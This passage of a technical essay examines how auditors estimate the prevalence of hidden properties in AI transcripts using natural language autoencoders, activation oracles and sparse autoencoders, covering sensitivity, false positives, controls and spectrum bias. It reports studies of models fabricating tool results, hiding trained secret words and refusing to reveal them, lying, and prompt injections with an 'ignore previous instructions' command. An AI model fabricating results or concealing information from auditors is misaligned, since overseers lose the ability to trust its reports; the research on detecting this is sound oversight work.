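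The comparison also favored the NLA because Qwen received eight texts for each token, or 32 to 64 per document. The result is good evidence that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't measure how often an auditor would recover that information from one text.

These controls also don't transfer to every model. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the documents alone. If a model can already report the attribute, recovering it provides little evidence of hidden knowledge, so the experimenter has to find attributes that the model can't report.

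### Fabricated results

The fabrication test comes closest to what auditors look for. Qwen3-8B gets a clerical task, such as finding an identifier, a citation or the status of a request, but the tool it needs is broken. Bazzani and Mossing kept only the episodes in which Qwen reliably invented the missing value across 24 samples and didn't disclose it.

Qwen must have invented the value, since it had no way to look it up, but it may not represent the value as invented. It might produce a plausible licence number in the same way as any other likely text, with no internal sign that the number is false. The fraction c is therefore unknown, and the recovery rate may understate the tool's sensitivity. The activations must carry some sign of fabrication in at least some episodes, because some texts referred to things like "mock license records" and only about 1% of texts about honest transcripts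 reached the cut-off.

The results also varied greatly between NLAs that differed only in their random seed, so Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare training methods. An auditor would have the same problem, because a recovery rate measured on an NLA from one training run may not hold for another NLA built the same way.

The evidence for encoding is even weaker in a related test. Qwen received 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. Bazzani and Mossing classed an error as influenced by the mark if Qwen answered correctly without it, and as uninfluenced if Qwen gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge then read the NLA's text for 438 cases of each kind and tried to identify which errors were influenced. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a random influenced case above a random uninfluenced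 one, so it doesn't measure sensitivity at any particular cut-off.

This score barely changed with better NLAs or with training beyond the first 100 steps. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little about what the model would have done under a different prompt. If so, the test can't measure how often the tool misses content that is there.

### What changed the recovery rate

The choice of layer affected the recovery of injected concepts as well as secret words. Bazzani and Mossing's baseline NLA recovered a concept injected at layer 12 more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18 than from those at layer 24. They then trained an NLA that receives activations from layers 8 to 35 at once but still reconstructs only layer 24. It recovered more of the injected concepts and more of the six secret words that are easier to read at earlier layers, and it did about as well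 as the baseline or better on the other tests. Some of the baseline's misses were therefore due to the layer it read.

A simple model explains why averaging activations over a wider window hurt recovery of the secret word but at first helped with fabrications. Suppose the content adds a component of size s to an activation, and unrelated material adds noise of size σ along the same direction, independent from token to token. Averaging over w tokens reduces the noise to σ/√w.

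If only one token carries the content, averaging also reduces the signal to s/w, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

s / (σ√w),

which falls as the window grows. This fits the Taboo models, where the NLA's texts name the word mostly at the start of the assistant's turn. If all L tokens of a passage carry the content, the signal stays at s while the window remains inside the passage, and the ratio is

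s√w / σ,

which rises. Once the window is longer than the passage, the signal shrinks to sL/w and the ratio falls again. With a 16-token passage, a 16-token window improves the ratio fourfold, and a 64-token window only twofold. Fabrications followed this pattern because any activation in the invented passage was about equally likely to reveal the invention. The real gain is probably smaller than the model predicts, since neighbouring activations are not independent.

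Some of the loss with wide windows came from how the NLA was trained, not from dilution. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA partly on activations averaged over windows of 4 to 256 tokens, and at wide windows it recovered more secret words and injected concepts than an NLA trained only on single positions.

Longer training had mixed effects. Across 12 training runs, every score rose steeply during the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, recovery of secret words and injected concepts kept rising for most of training, scores for author age and for the influence of hints stayed flat, and scores for historical period and maths methods fell.

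Each text can be at most 150 tokens long, so the verbalizer may leave out the historical period to make room for details that help more in rebuilding the vector. In the extreme case, it could copy the source text. Texts from an experimental NLA that read 12 neighbouring activations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source on average, compared with 2.8 for the baseline.

Bazzani and Mossing also added a reward for true claims during a short final phase of training. The texts became more accurate, but recovery of injected concepts fell. An auditor who switches to a more accurate version of a tool should therefore measure its recovery rate again.

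### The known-answer evaluations in Anthropic's NLA paper

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation would contain. Bazzani and Mossing describe one in which the model reads roughly 30 multiple-choice questions, with a mark either always on the correct option or always on a wrong one. The NLA's output should reveal which. Where the mark appears is a fact about the prompt, whereas Bazzani and Mossing's version tests whether the mark changed the model's answer.

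Scores improved during training for all three models tested, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but some gains were small. On a test called Classification, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- The chosen activation doesn't contain the information.
- The evaluation is noisy.
- The information is hard to put into words, even for a perfect verbalizer.

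Each explanation for a failure would affect a prevalence estimate differently. If the information is nowhere in the model, the control is faulty and the failure isn't a miss. If the model holds the information at another layer or token, the failure is a miss, because the choice of layer and token is part of the instrument. A noisy evaluation could make the recovery rate too high or too low. If the information is hard to verbalize, the misses are real, and better training may not remove them.

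An accuracy of 86% also doesn't determine the sensitivity. In a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of both answers, accuracy is the average of S and 1 − F, so 86% could mean a sensitivity of 72% with no false positives, or a sensitivity of 100% with a false-positive rate of 28%. Those two instruments would give very different results in an audit of a rare property.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all five tests. They use the tests to compare NLAs with each other, especially at different stages of training. Since the answers can be worked out from the input, a high score is weak evidence that an NLA can recover content that can't be inferred from the transcript.

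### Why a reconstruction score is not a sensitivity

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. It would be easy to read their scores of 0.6 to 0.8 as saying that the texts report 60 to 80% of what the model represents. But sensitivity counts the cases of one property that the instrument finds, and FVE averages squared errors over everything in the activation.

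A rare property hardly affects that average. Suppose 1% of activations have the property, and it adds a component whose squared length is 5% of the total variance. The property then accounts for 0.01 × 0.99 × 5%, or about 0.05%, of the variance. If nothing else in the activation predicts that component, an NLA that never mentioned the property, and so had zero sensitivity to it, could still reach an FVE of 0.9995.

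Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source document, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the corresponding NLA. So, at least for Qwen3-8B, a reconstructor can score at the lower end of Anthropic's range without any description of the activation.

Scores on the known-answer tests also did not closely track reconstruction quality. The initial phase of Anthropic's training typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, so reconstruction quality roughly doubled over the rest of training, while the Classification score rose by three points. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout but did best on four of the five tests. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

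*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how much a single claim matters to reconstruction, using one released NLA's reconstructor to measure which of two texts better matched an activation. The NLA's text for the right activation matched better than texts for activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the other text was fluent and differed only in one false claim, the NLA's text matched better in 60.2% of 35 comparisons. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is not clearly better than chance.

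A text can therefore identify its activation perfectly even when the truth of a given claim in it hardly affects reconstruction. One weakness of the experiment is that Denamganaï treated the NLA's own text as the true account. NLA texts often contain false claims, which would move the result towards 50%.

Sparse autoencoders have the same gap between reconstruction and recovery, and it is easier to measure because researchers can build artificial activations from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 known features into vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time and some much rarer than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most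 frequent, so the autoencoders missed rare features despite respectable reconstruction scores.

### How reliably sparse autoencoder features fire

Even if the dictionary has a feature for the property, the feature may not fire on every text that has the property. Researchers name a feature using texts that activate it, so those texts can't show the cases it misses. To measure these misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 text snippets that activated each feature, had a language model write 10 new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

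They applied this to autoencoders for the small open model Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 92 to 94% for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 85 to 87% for dictionaries of about a million. Some features did far worse, even though their meaning seemed clear. Of 1,347 features that scored high on an automated interpretability test, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth.

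The new texts might have been poor imitations, so human judges compared them with the originals without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of further real examples. In most of the failures, therefore, the feature missed content that was present.

The averages are still probably too optimistic for an audit, because Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens and those that often stopped firing when the snippet was shortened. This removed 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the largest ones. A feature for an unspoken suspicion could easily be rare or context-dependent enough to be excluded.

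The test also compares a feature only with its own examples. A feature labelled "mathematics" might never fire on algebra because a separate algebra feature fires instead. Its examples would then contain no algebra, and neither would the new texts, so the feature could score 100% while missing a large part of what its label covers.

In later work on rarer features, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each activation. They paraphrased texts on which a feature fired and checked whether it still fired. For rare features, which in this study fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as k rose from 32 to 128. The number of features in the dictionary made little difference.

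Huang and colleagues found that keeping more features (a larger k) makes them less reliable, because more of them lie close to the cut-off, where a small change in wording can reorder them and push some out. Features nearest the cut-off dropped out in 94.1% of cases and those furthest from it in 0.6%. In their largest dictionary, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k increased over the same range, so choosing k for the best reconstruction would have produced the least reliable rare features. Changing the training objective to penalize such reorderings raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts.

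Tian and colleagues had found that autoencoders with more active features were more sensitive on average, the opposite of Huang and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Tian and colleagues filtered out many rare features, and because their main autoencoders use a separate threshold for each feature, so features don't compete for a fixed number of places.

Paraphrase tests start from cases where the feature fired, so they can't count cases it would never have caught. Artificial data avoid this limitation. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides 16,384 known features and measures each learned feature's recall (another word for sensitivity) and precision (the share of its firings that are correct). These rates are for artificial activations, though, and a real model's features may be harder or easier to find.

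### Different recovery rates from the same tool

Torrielli and colleagues' experiments show how much the recovery rate depends on the content, even with the same NLA, layer and judge. Besides secret words, they tested prompts in which an attacker had inserted instructions into ordinary data, and replies in which the model lied. The table gives the share of tokens for which the judge classified the NLA's text as describing the attack or the deception.

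| Tokens read | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the attacker's instruction | 24.4% | 23.3% |
| Elsewhere in the same message | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| In lying replies | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| In honest replies | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The false-positive rates are the same for both kinds of content, but the recovery rate is five to seven times higher for the attacker's instructions. Those instructions are written out in the prompt, so text inversion may help the tool recover them. A lie may also leave no trace at many tokens in a reply, in which case the tool isn't missing anything there.

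The success rate also depends on which token positions are read. Torrielli and colleagues trained a method to rank tokens using only their place in the chat. On three of their four datasets, reading the top 5% of tokens achieved 95.8% of the success rate achieved by reading all of them. They trained the ranking on labelled examples of the same threat, which an auditor looking for an unconfirmed property wouldn't have.

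A recovery rate is therefore specific to the content, the layer, the positions and the decision rule. For example, Bazzani and Mossing's score for secret words is how often a judge can name the word in three guesses from one text about layer 24, read at the token that opens the assistant's turn. To divide the detection rate for an unspoken suspicion by that score, an auditor would need separate evidence that the suspicion is about as easy to recover as the secret word.

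## Whether recovery on controls carries over to the hidden property

An auditor who corrects a detection rate with a recovery rate from controls assumes that the detector finds natural cases of the hidden property as often as it finds planted content. Nobody has labelled the natural cases, so the auditor can't check this directly. The corrected estimate will be too low if planted content is easier to detect than natural cases, and too high if it is harder.

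### Easy controls and hard controls

Let S_c be the instrument's sensitivity to the content in the controls and S_h its sensitivity to natural cases of the hidden property. Suppose that false positives are close to zero, and ignore sampling error. Then p = πS_h, and the corrected estimate is

p / S_c = π · (S_h / S_c).

If the controls are easier to detect than natural cases, S_h/S_c is below 1 and the estimate is too low. Suppose the instrument flags 2.4% of transcripts and recovers the known content in 80% of controls, which gives a corrected estimate of 3%. If the instrument's sensitivity to the hidden property is only 20%, the true prevalence is 12%. The 3% is still a valid lower bound, and slightly tighter than the raw 2.4%, but reporting it as an upper bound would understate the prevalence by a factor of four.

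If the controls are harder to detect than natural cases, the estimate is too high. With a control recovery of 20% and a true sensitivity of 80%, the auditor would report a prevalence of 12% when the true prevalence is 3%. The auditor can then use p/S_c as an upper bound on prevalence, but has to use p itself as the lower bound.

Correcting for a known false-positive rate F doesn't change the direction of the error. The corrected estimate is π(S_h − F)/(S_c − F), which is still too low when the controls are easier to detect, provided both sensitivities exceed F.

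Running more controls doesn't help either, because they would make the estimate of S_c more precise but wouldn't measure the ratio of S_h to S_c. In the worked audit, the upper limit of 19.6% came from dividing by 21.2%, the lowest plausible sensitivity to the control content. If the instrument is half as sensitive to the hidden property as to the control content, the upper limit doubles to 39%.

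### Sensitivity is an average over kinds of case

Natural cases of a property can differ from one another. One model might suspect a test because it recognises a benchmark question, and another because a detail in the scenario looks implausible. If the instrument has a different sensitivity to each kind of case, its overall sensitivity is

S_h = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …,

where each w is the share of natural cases that are of that kind.

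Suppose the detector can't detect half of the cases and catches 60% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is then 30%, so if it flags 2.4% of transcripts, 8% have the property. If the auditor's controls all resemble the detectable cases, the auditor will measure a sensitivity of 60% and estimate that only 4% have the property.

Auditing 50,000 transcripts instead of 500 would measure the 2.4% more precisely, but it would not reveal the invisible half of the cases, and the estimate would stay at 4%. Reading more tokens in each transcript might raise detection of the visible cases towards 100%, but the invisible ones would still produce no flags. If the invisible kind occurred in 40% of transcripts instead of 4%, the detector would still flag only 2.4% of them all.

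*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* discusses a similar case in medicine, where about 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis have an antibody called rheumatoid factor. Even a perfect test for the antibody would miss the other 20% of patients, however large the sample. The paper also points out that the usual definition of sensitivity doesn't specify which population the affected people come from.

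The same instrument can have a different sensitivity in another population because the shares w can change. If 90% of cases were of the visible kind, the instrument above would have a sensitivity of 54% instead of 30%. A sensitivity that is correct for one model's coding transcripts may therefore be wrong for the same model's conversations, or for the next version of the model.

### Spectrum bias

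Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) examined a dipstick test for urinary tract infection in 366 consecutive adult patients. It says spectrum bias occurs when a test's sensitivity or specificity differs between patients with different clinical manifestations of the disease. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016), Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that a study with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test performs in practice.

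Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the effect using diseases that are matters of degree. Diabetes, for instance, is defined by a blood glucose level above a threshold. A noisy measurement is more likely to miss someone just above the threshold than someone far above it, so sensitivity depends on how many patients are near the threshold. In their simulations with 20% of people affected, sensitivity was 85% when the trait followed a single bell curve and 98% when it followed a distribution with two separate peaks.

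Planted controls usually resemble the second distribution, because the experimenter either adds the content or doesn't. Natural suspicion probably comes in degrees, with many weak cases. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* describes the same problem in medical studies that recruit people with and without a disease separately. These studies tend to select people whose disease status is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice.

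Checking that a control contains its content can make recovery on controls a worse guide to recovery on the hidden property. Checks like the one that led Bazzani and Mossing to drop xylophones are reasonable, but they remove weakly encoded content, which a detector is most likely to miss. This is a reason to expect planted controls to be easier to detect than natural cases, although it doesn't prove that they are for any particular property.

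Easy negative controls cause a different error. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical test for bacterial infection with a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study that compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity 92%. If 10% of that population is infected, 14.4% will test positive. Correcting this figure with the clinic study's error rates gives

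(14.4% − 3%) / (97% − 3%) ≈ 12.1%,

which is above the true prevalence, even though the infected patients in the study were easier to detect than those in the population. The orthopaedic patients made the false-positive rate look like 3% when it was really 8%. So easy positive controls only guarantee a lower bound if the auditor hasn't also underestimated the false positives.

### The same hidden words, with different training and prompts

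In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) measured how much recovery can vary for the same content. They trained 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Half of the copies learned to give clues to the word, and the other half also learned to refuse requests to reveal it. An activation oracle trained on the original model then read activations from the copies' replies to five kinds of prompt. The table shows how often the oracle's answer was the exact word.

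| What the prompt asked for | Clue-giving copies | Refusing copies |
|---|---|---|
| A hint | 93% | 36% |
| Thinking about the word without revealing it | 66% | 20% |
| The word itself | 58% | 0.4% |
| Fixed or uninformative text | 71% | 1.6% |
| Something unrelated | 0% | 0% |

These figures are averages over the five words. Each is based on 250 answers, except the last figure for the refusing copies, which is based on 125.

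If an auditor detected the property in 2.4% of cases and used the clue-giving copies with hint prompts as controls, the corrected estimate would be 2.6%. Using the refusing copies instead would give 6.6% with hint prompts and about 12% with prompts to think about the word. All three sets of controls use the same oracle and the same five words.

Some of the rates may be low because the word is absent from those activations, not because the oracle missed it. Bersia and Gaintseva checked this by subtracting the original model's average activation from each copy's and ranking the roughly 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference pointed to them. When the refusing copies answered hint prompts, the hidden word always ranked in about the top 1,600. When they answered requests for the word itself, its rank ranged from about 39,000 to 144,000, which is no better than chance overall.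 The 0.4% is therefore weak evidence about the oracle's sensitivity. Linear probes could identify the hidden word almost perfectly, but they may have learned to recognise each fine-tuned copy rather than its word.

The drop from 93% to 36% on hint prompts is better evidence of a real difference in sensitivity. The refusing copies declined about 30% of these prompts, but even if none of those refusals contained the word, recovery from the remaining replies would still be only about 52%. The clues may account for some of the 93%, since the oracle read activations from text that described the word. But it recovered the word 71% of the time when the clue-giving copies wrote fixed or uninformative text, so the clues can't explain all of its success.

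Recovery also depended on the word. In a separate tally of exact answers for the refusing copies on hint prompts, recovery averaged 43% but ranged from 26% for "leaf" to 56% for "flag". An auditor who chose "flag" as the only control word would get a sensitivity about twice as high as one who chose "leaf".

Bersia and Gaintseva also found that oracles can fail to report particular concepts and that training can reduce readability, so a high average recovery rate doesn't guarantee that an oracle can report the concept an auditor is looking for. They tested only one small model and five planted words, and they caution that such words may not represent naturally concealed information, such as a backdoor or a latent goal.

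### A reading tool applied to a fine-tuned copy

An auditor may have to examine a fine-tuned copy of a model when only the original has an NLA. Torrielli and colleagues covered this case in their secret-word experiments by applying each original model's NLA unchanged to the fine-tuned copies.

The NLA's texts named the copy's own word at 14 to 27% of all token positions, depending on the model. Rates for individual words ranged from 10% for "ship" in Llama-3.3-70B to 34% for "snow" in Gemma-3-27B. "Ship" had the lowest rate in three of the four models.

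So an NLA can recover content that fine-tuning added after the NLA was trained. The experiment doesn't show how much sensitivity the NLA loses on a fine-tuned copy, because the original models had no secret word to recover. The fine-tuning also taught only one narrow behaviour, using low-rank adapters, which make a restricted change to a model's weights. More extensive training might change the activations more and reduce recovery.

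These rates are also for single positions. An instrument might read 50 random positions and flag a transcript when any of the resulting texts names the word. At a rate of 14% per position, its sensitivity would be above 99.9% if the positions were independent. Even though they aren't independent, the instrument would probably still flag nearly every transcript with a planted word. The auditor would then have a recovery rate close to 100% but would not know how quickly that rate falls for fainter content.

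### Controls graded by difficulty

One remedy is to build controls at several levels of difficulty. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a parallel case, a laboratory study by Bigelow in which trained police officers tried to identify which drug a person had taken. The officers were less accurate at the lower dose for every drug tested at more than one dose, but Bigelow highlighted results from doses three and six times the usual prescription. Reporting accuracy at each dose would have shown readers how far it fell.

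For injected concepts, the dose is the length of the added vector. A simple model shows how much it can matter. Suppose an instrument gives each transcript a score with bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ, and flags scores above a cut-off that gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If the content raises the score by d, the sensitivity is

S = Φ(d/σ − 2.33),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. In the table below, the full-strength control has a sensitivity of 80%. The last column gives the corrected estimate for a detection rate of 2.4%.

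| Strength of natural cases compared with the control | Sensitivity | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 1.8% |
| Half | 23% | 6.4% |
| A quarter | 6% | 27% |

Halving the strength reduces sensitivity by more than two thirds, because most cases then fall below the cut-off. Real detectors may lose sensitivity at a different rate, which an auditor can measure by injecting the same concept at several strengths.

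Difficulty can also depend on how explicit the content is. In Torrielli and colleagues' prompt-injection tests, the plainest attack only appended an instruction to the data, while the most explicit also included a false answer and a command to ignore previous instructions. On Gemma-3-27B, the NLA's texts described an attack more often inside the attacker's text than elsewhere in the message. The difference was 21 percentage points for the plainest attack and 29 points for the most explicit. The other three models showed the same pattern. But even the plainest attack is written out in the prompt, so this scale doesn't extend to content that the model never reads or writes.

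Graded controls show how sensitivity changes with difficulty, but not how difficult the natural cases are. Comparing the scores of flagged transcripts with those of the controls would make natural cases look easier to detect than they are, because the comparison leaves out the cases the detector missed, which scored below the cut-off.

### Matching the controls to the target

When researchers have to recruit affected and unaffected people separately, Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend making the sample as similar as possible to the population in which doctors will use the test. For an audit of coding transcripts, this means planting content in transcripts from the same collection and running the whole instrument on them, with the same layer, token sampling, grader and decision rule as in the audit.

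The position of the content also needs to match. A sample of 50 random tokens always includes content present at every token, but usually misses content present at only 1% of tokens. An injection at every token would therefore be a poor control for a suspicion that appears briefly. The choice of layer matters for the same reason, as Bazzani and Mossing's experiments showed. Strength is hardest to match because nobody has measured it for natural cases.

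An auditor who can't match the controls to natural cases on every characteristic can try to model the effects of the unmatched ones. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test and a colposcopy, followed by a biopsy if the colposcopy showed abnormalities. Using logistic models, they found that a woman's human papillomavirus test result, her age and the study setting affected the smear test's sensitivity or specificity. An auditor could fit a similar model to the controls, predicting recovery from the strength of the content, the number of tokens that carry it and the type of transcript, and then use the model to estimate sensitivity at values that seem plausible for natural cases.

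Elie and Coste could check the smear test on real patients, whereas an auditor can fit the sensitivity model only to planted content. If a suspicion that the network formed on its own is encoded differently from an injected vector or a trained secret, controls that match it on every measured characteristic can still give the wrong sensitivity.

### A range of sensitivities

Because matching is imperfect, a range of values for S_h is easier to defend than a single one. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* found a sensitivity of 88.5%, but gives 58 to 74% as a realistic range for patients in an emergency department. It lowered the figure because earlier reviews had found that comparing severely ill patients with healthy people typically inflates sensitivity by 15 to 30 percentage points. For a detection rate of 2.4% with no false positives, the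 same adjustment would raise the corrected estimate from 2.7% to between 3.2 and 4.1%.

Auditors of language models have no comparable body of reviews, so they have to set the range by argument. One way is to use two sets of controls, one that should be easier to detect than the hidden property and one that should be harder. The easy set gives a lower bound on prevalence and the hard set gives an upper bound. If Bersia and Gaintseva's 93% and 20% were the recovery rates on the easy and hard sets, a detection rate of 2.4% would imply a prevalence between 2.6% and about 12%, before allowing for sampling error.

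The upper bound is less reliable than the lower bound. It fails if the detector cannot find a large share of natural cases, since even difficult controls may all be of a kind it can find. The lower bound still holds in that case because undetectable cases only add to the true prevalence.

The auditor can also report how low sensitivity would have to be for prevalence to reach a level that matters. With a detection rate of 2.4% and no false positives, prevalence exceeds 10% only if sensitivity is below 24%, and 50% only if it is below 4.8%. If the instrument recovers 30% of even the faintest controls that resemble the audited transcripts, then most transcripts could have the property only if natural cases were much fainter than those controls, or if most of them were of a kind the instrument can't detect.

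## Experiments that measure false detections

The lower bound on prevalence, (p − F)/(1 − F), holds no matter how many cases the detector misses, but it can fail if the auditor underestimates the false-positive rate, F. Each extra percentage point of F lowers the bound by about one point. In the audit that flags 12 of 500 transcripts, a false-positive rate of 2.4% would account for all 12 flags.

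### How many flags are false

The share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call precision, depends on prevalence as well as on the instrument:

precision = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F).

Suppose 1% of transcripts have the property, and the instrument has a sensitivity of 30% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In 10,000 transcripts, it flags 30 of the 100 that have the property and 99 of the 9,900 that lack it, so 77% of its 129 flags are false. Even with perfect sensitivity, about half of the flags would be false. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help more, leaving about a quarter of the flags false even if sensitivity stayed at 30%.

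Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect in financial data, where they could identify false detections from official records. Their detector searched stock-index futures prices for sudden moves that might mark a US economic announcement. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates, in which real announcements made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the candidates. Respectively, 0%, 9.0% and 81.7% of the detections were false. Averaging the precision on the first two sets would predict that 95.5% of the detections in the third were real, but only 18.3% were. Similarly, a poor detector would look precise on a test set in which nearly every transcript has the property.

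False flags also distort any later study of the flagged cases. Suppose the model cheats in 50% of the transcripts where it suspects it is being tested and in 10% of the others. If 77% of the flags are false, and cheating doesn't affect which transcripts the detector flags, an auditor who examines only flagged transcripts will find cheating in about 19% of them.

The error can also go the other way. In the futures data, false detections lowered one measure of the market's response and raised another calculated from the same price windows. They also partly resembled real events, because the detector had selected both for large price moves. A detector that reacts to the word "grader" would likewise produce false detections full of talk about graders, and the auditor might conclude that such talk is typical of models that suspect a test.

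### Text inversion

Text inversion, in which a reading tool reproduces nearby words, can also cause false detections. If a transcript mentions a grading script, the tool may recover the word "grading" and report that the model suspects a test, whether or not the model does. Much of the training for activation oracles encourages text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues used roughly a million training examples, and about 600,000 of them trained the oracles to predict the text before or after a token.

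*Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested for text inversion by keeping the text fixed while changing what the model had read earlier. Qwen3-32B received complete problems and versions with a necessary quantity withheld. The test used 54 fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions and didn't reveal whether anything was missing. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it flagged 59% of the complete problems as missing information. It must therefore have flagged the incomplete problems at nearly the same rate, so its flags are useless for estimating prevalence.

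The activations at those fragments may not have encoded the missing quantity. That would explain why the oracle's answers barely changed, but not why it raised so many false alarms.

The researchers also asked the oracle why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning, at about 2,300 points in its solutions to arithmetic problems. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. Removing the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone left about 5%. This filter may exclude real detections, because the oracle may have read something from the activations that the text also revealed. The researchers then edited earlier steps in 15 solutions without changing the tokens that the oracle read. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

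Text inversion doesn't explain every success. Torrielli and colleagues' secret-word models received identical prompts, yet the NLA's texts named different words. In the oracle study, the researchers added a weak "pirate" vector to Qwen's activations. The output hardly changed, and a language model that read only the output didn't detect the shift, but the oracle did. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed NLAs quoting some of the context verbatim. NLA texts are shorter than 500 tokens, so they can't reproduce many contexts in full, but one copied phrase could be enough to trigger a flag.

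### What the reader already knows

The tools that produce text are language models, so they can recover a name from an activation and then answer from their own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such tools. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into an ordinary language model. LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) trains a model to answer questions about all the activations from one layer.

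They began with factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. Their baseline was an ordinary copy of the model that received the text and the question but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, this baseline averaged 64% over six kinds of question, the same as LIT and well above the 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral-8B, the baseline beat both tools.

In a second test, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama, whose average accuracy was again 64%. LIT was still better on two questions about athletes, but its average score can be matched using only the input text and general knowledge. These questions therefore can't rule out that LIT works this way, though the result doesn't prove that it does.

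To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the target model on biographies of invented people. LIT identified a person's country 72% of the time when it matched what the name suggested. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes so that the facts the target learned no longer matched the names. LIT's answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones the target had learned. Neither tool got any answers right when both the names and the attributes were made up.

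Reversing this setup measures false positives instead of misses. Li and colleagues trained the reader, but not the target, on the invented people. The target had no information about them, so a faithful reader should score zero. Averaged over six attributes, LIT scored 27% and Patchscopes 37%. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes was counted correct if any of its several outputs contained the answer.

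In an audit, a reader that can recognise a benchmark question from an activation could report that the target model suspects a test, even if that model represented only the question's format.

Removing the activations directly tests whether the oracle's answers depend on them. In the oracle study, the researchers asked about topics that Qwen3 censors, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen3, so it had learned the same facts. An ordinary copy of Qwen with only the transcript did about as well, and on some prompts the oracle revealed more without activations than with them. An answer that the oracle also gives without activations is not evidence about what they contain. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, lists the oracle's own ability as a language model as a confound alongside text inversion.

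Li and colleagues' experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and mainly factual questions, and they didn't test NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that NLAs are less exposed to this problem because the verbalizer receives one activation and no question that might suggest an answer. When they asked one of their own oracles about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up explanation about making brand names memorable. Leaving out the question removes one cue, but the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and still has all of that model's general knowledge.

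### Confabulated details

NLA texts also contain claims that the activation's source text neither states nor obviously implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured these confabulations by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and having Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against the document. Claims about a document's theme were more often true than claims about named people or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a royal chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several of the last ten tokens were also more likely to be true.

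A tool that reconstructs the document will describe its theme correctly, and will repeat the description at neighbouring tokens because the surrounding text is nearly the same. Neither pattern therefore rules out text inversion. The researchers also limit their results to claims about the input, because they couldn't check claims about what the model was thinking.

Even so, recurrence suggests a stricter decision rule. Anthropic's instrument flags a transcript if any one of 50 texts is positive, so a single confabulation is enough to flag it. Suppose that 0.1% of texts about unaffected transcripts and 4% of texts about affected transcripts are positive, and that the texts are independent. The table compares Anthropic's rule with one that requires two positive texts, for 500 audited transcripts, 5% of them affected, and 400 negative controls.

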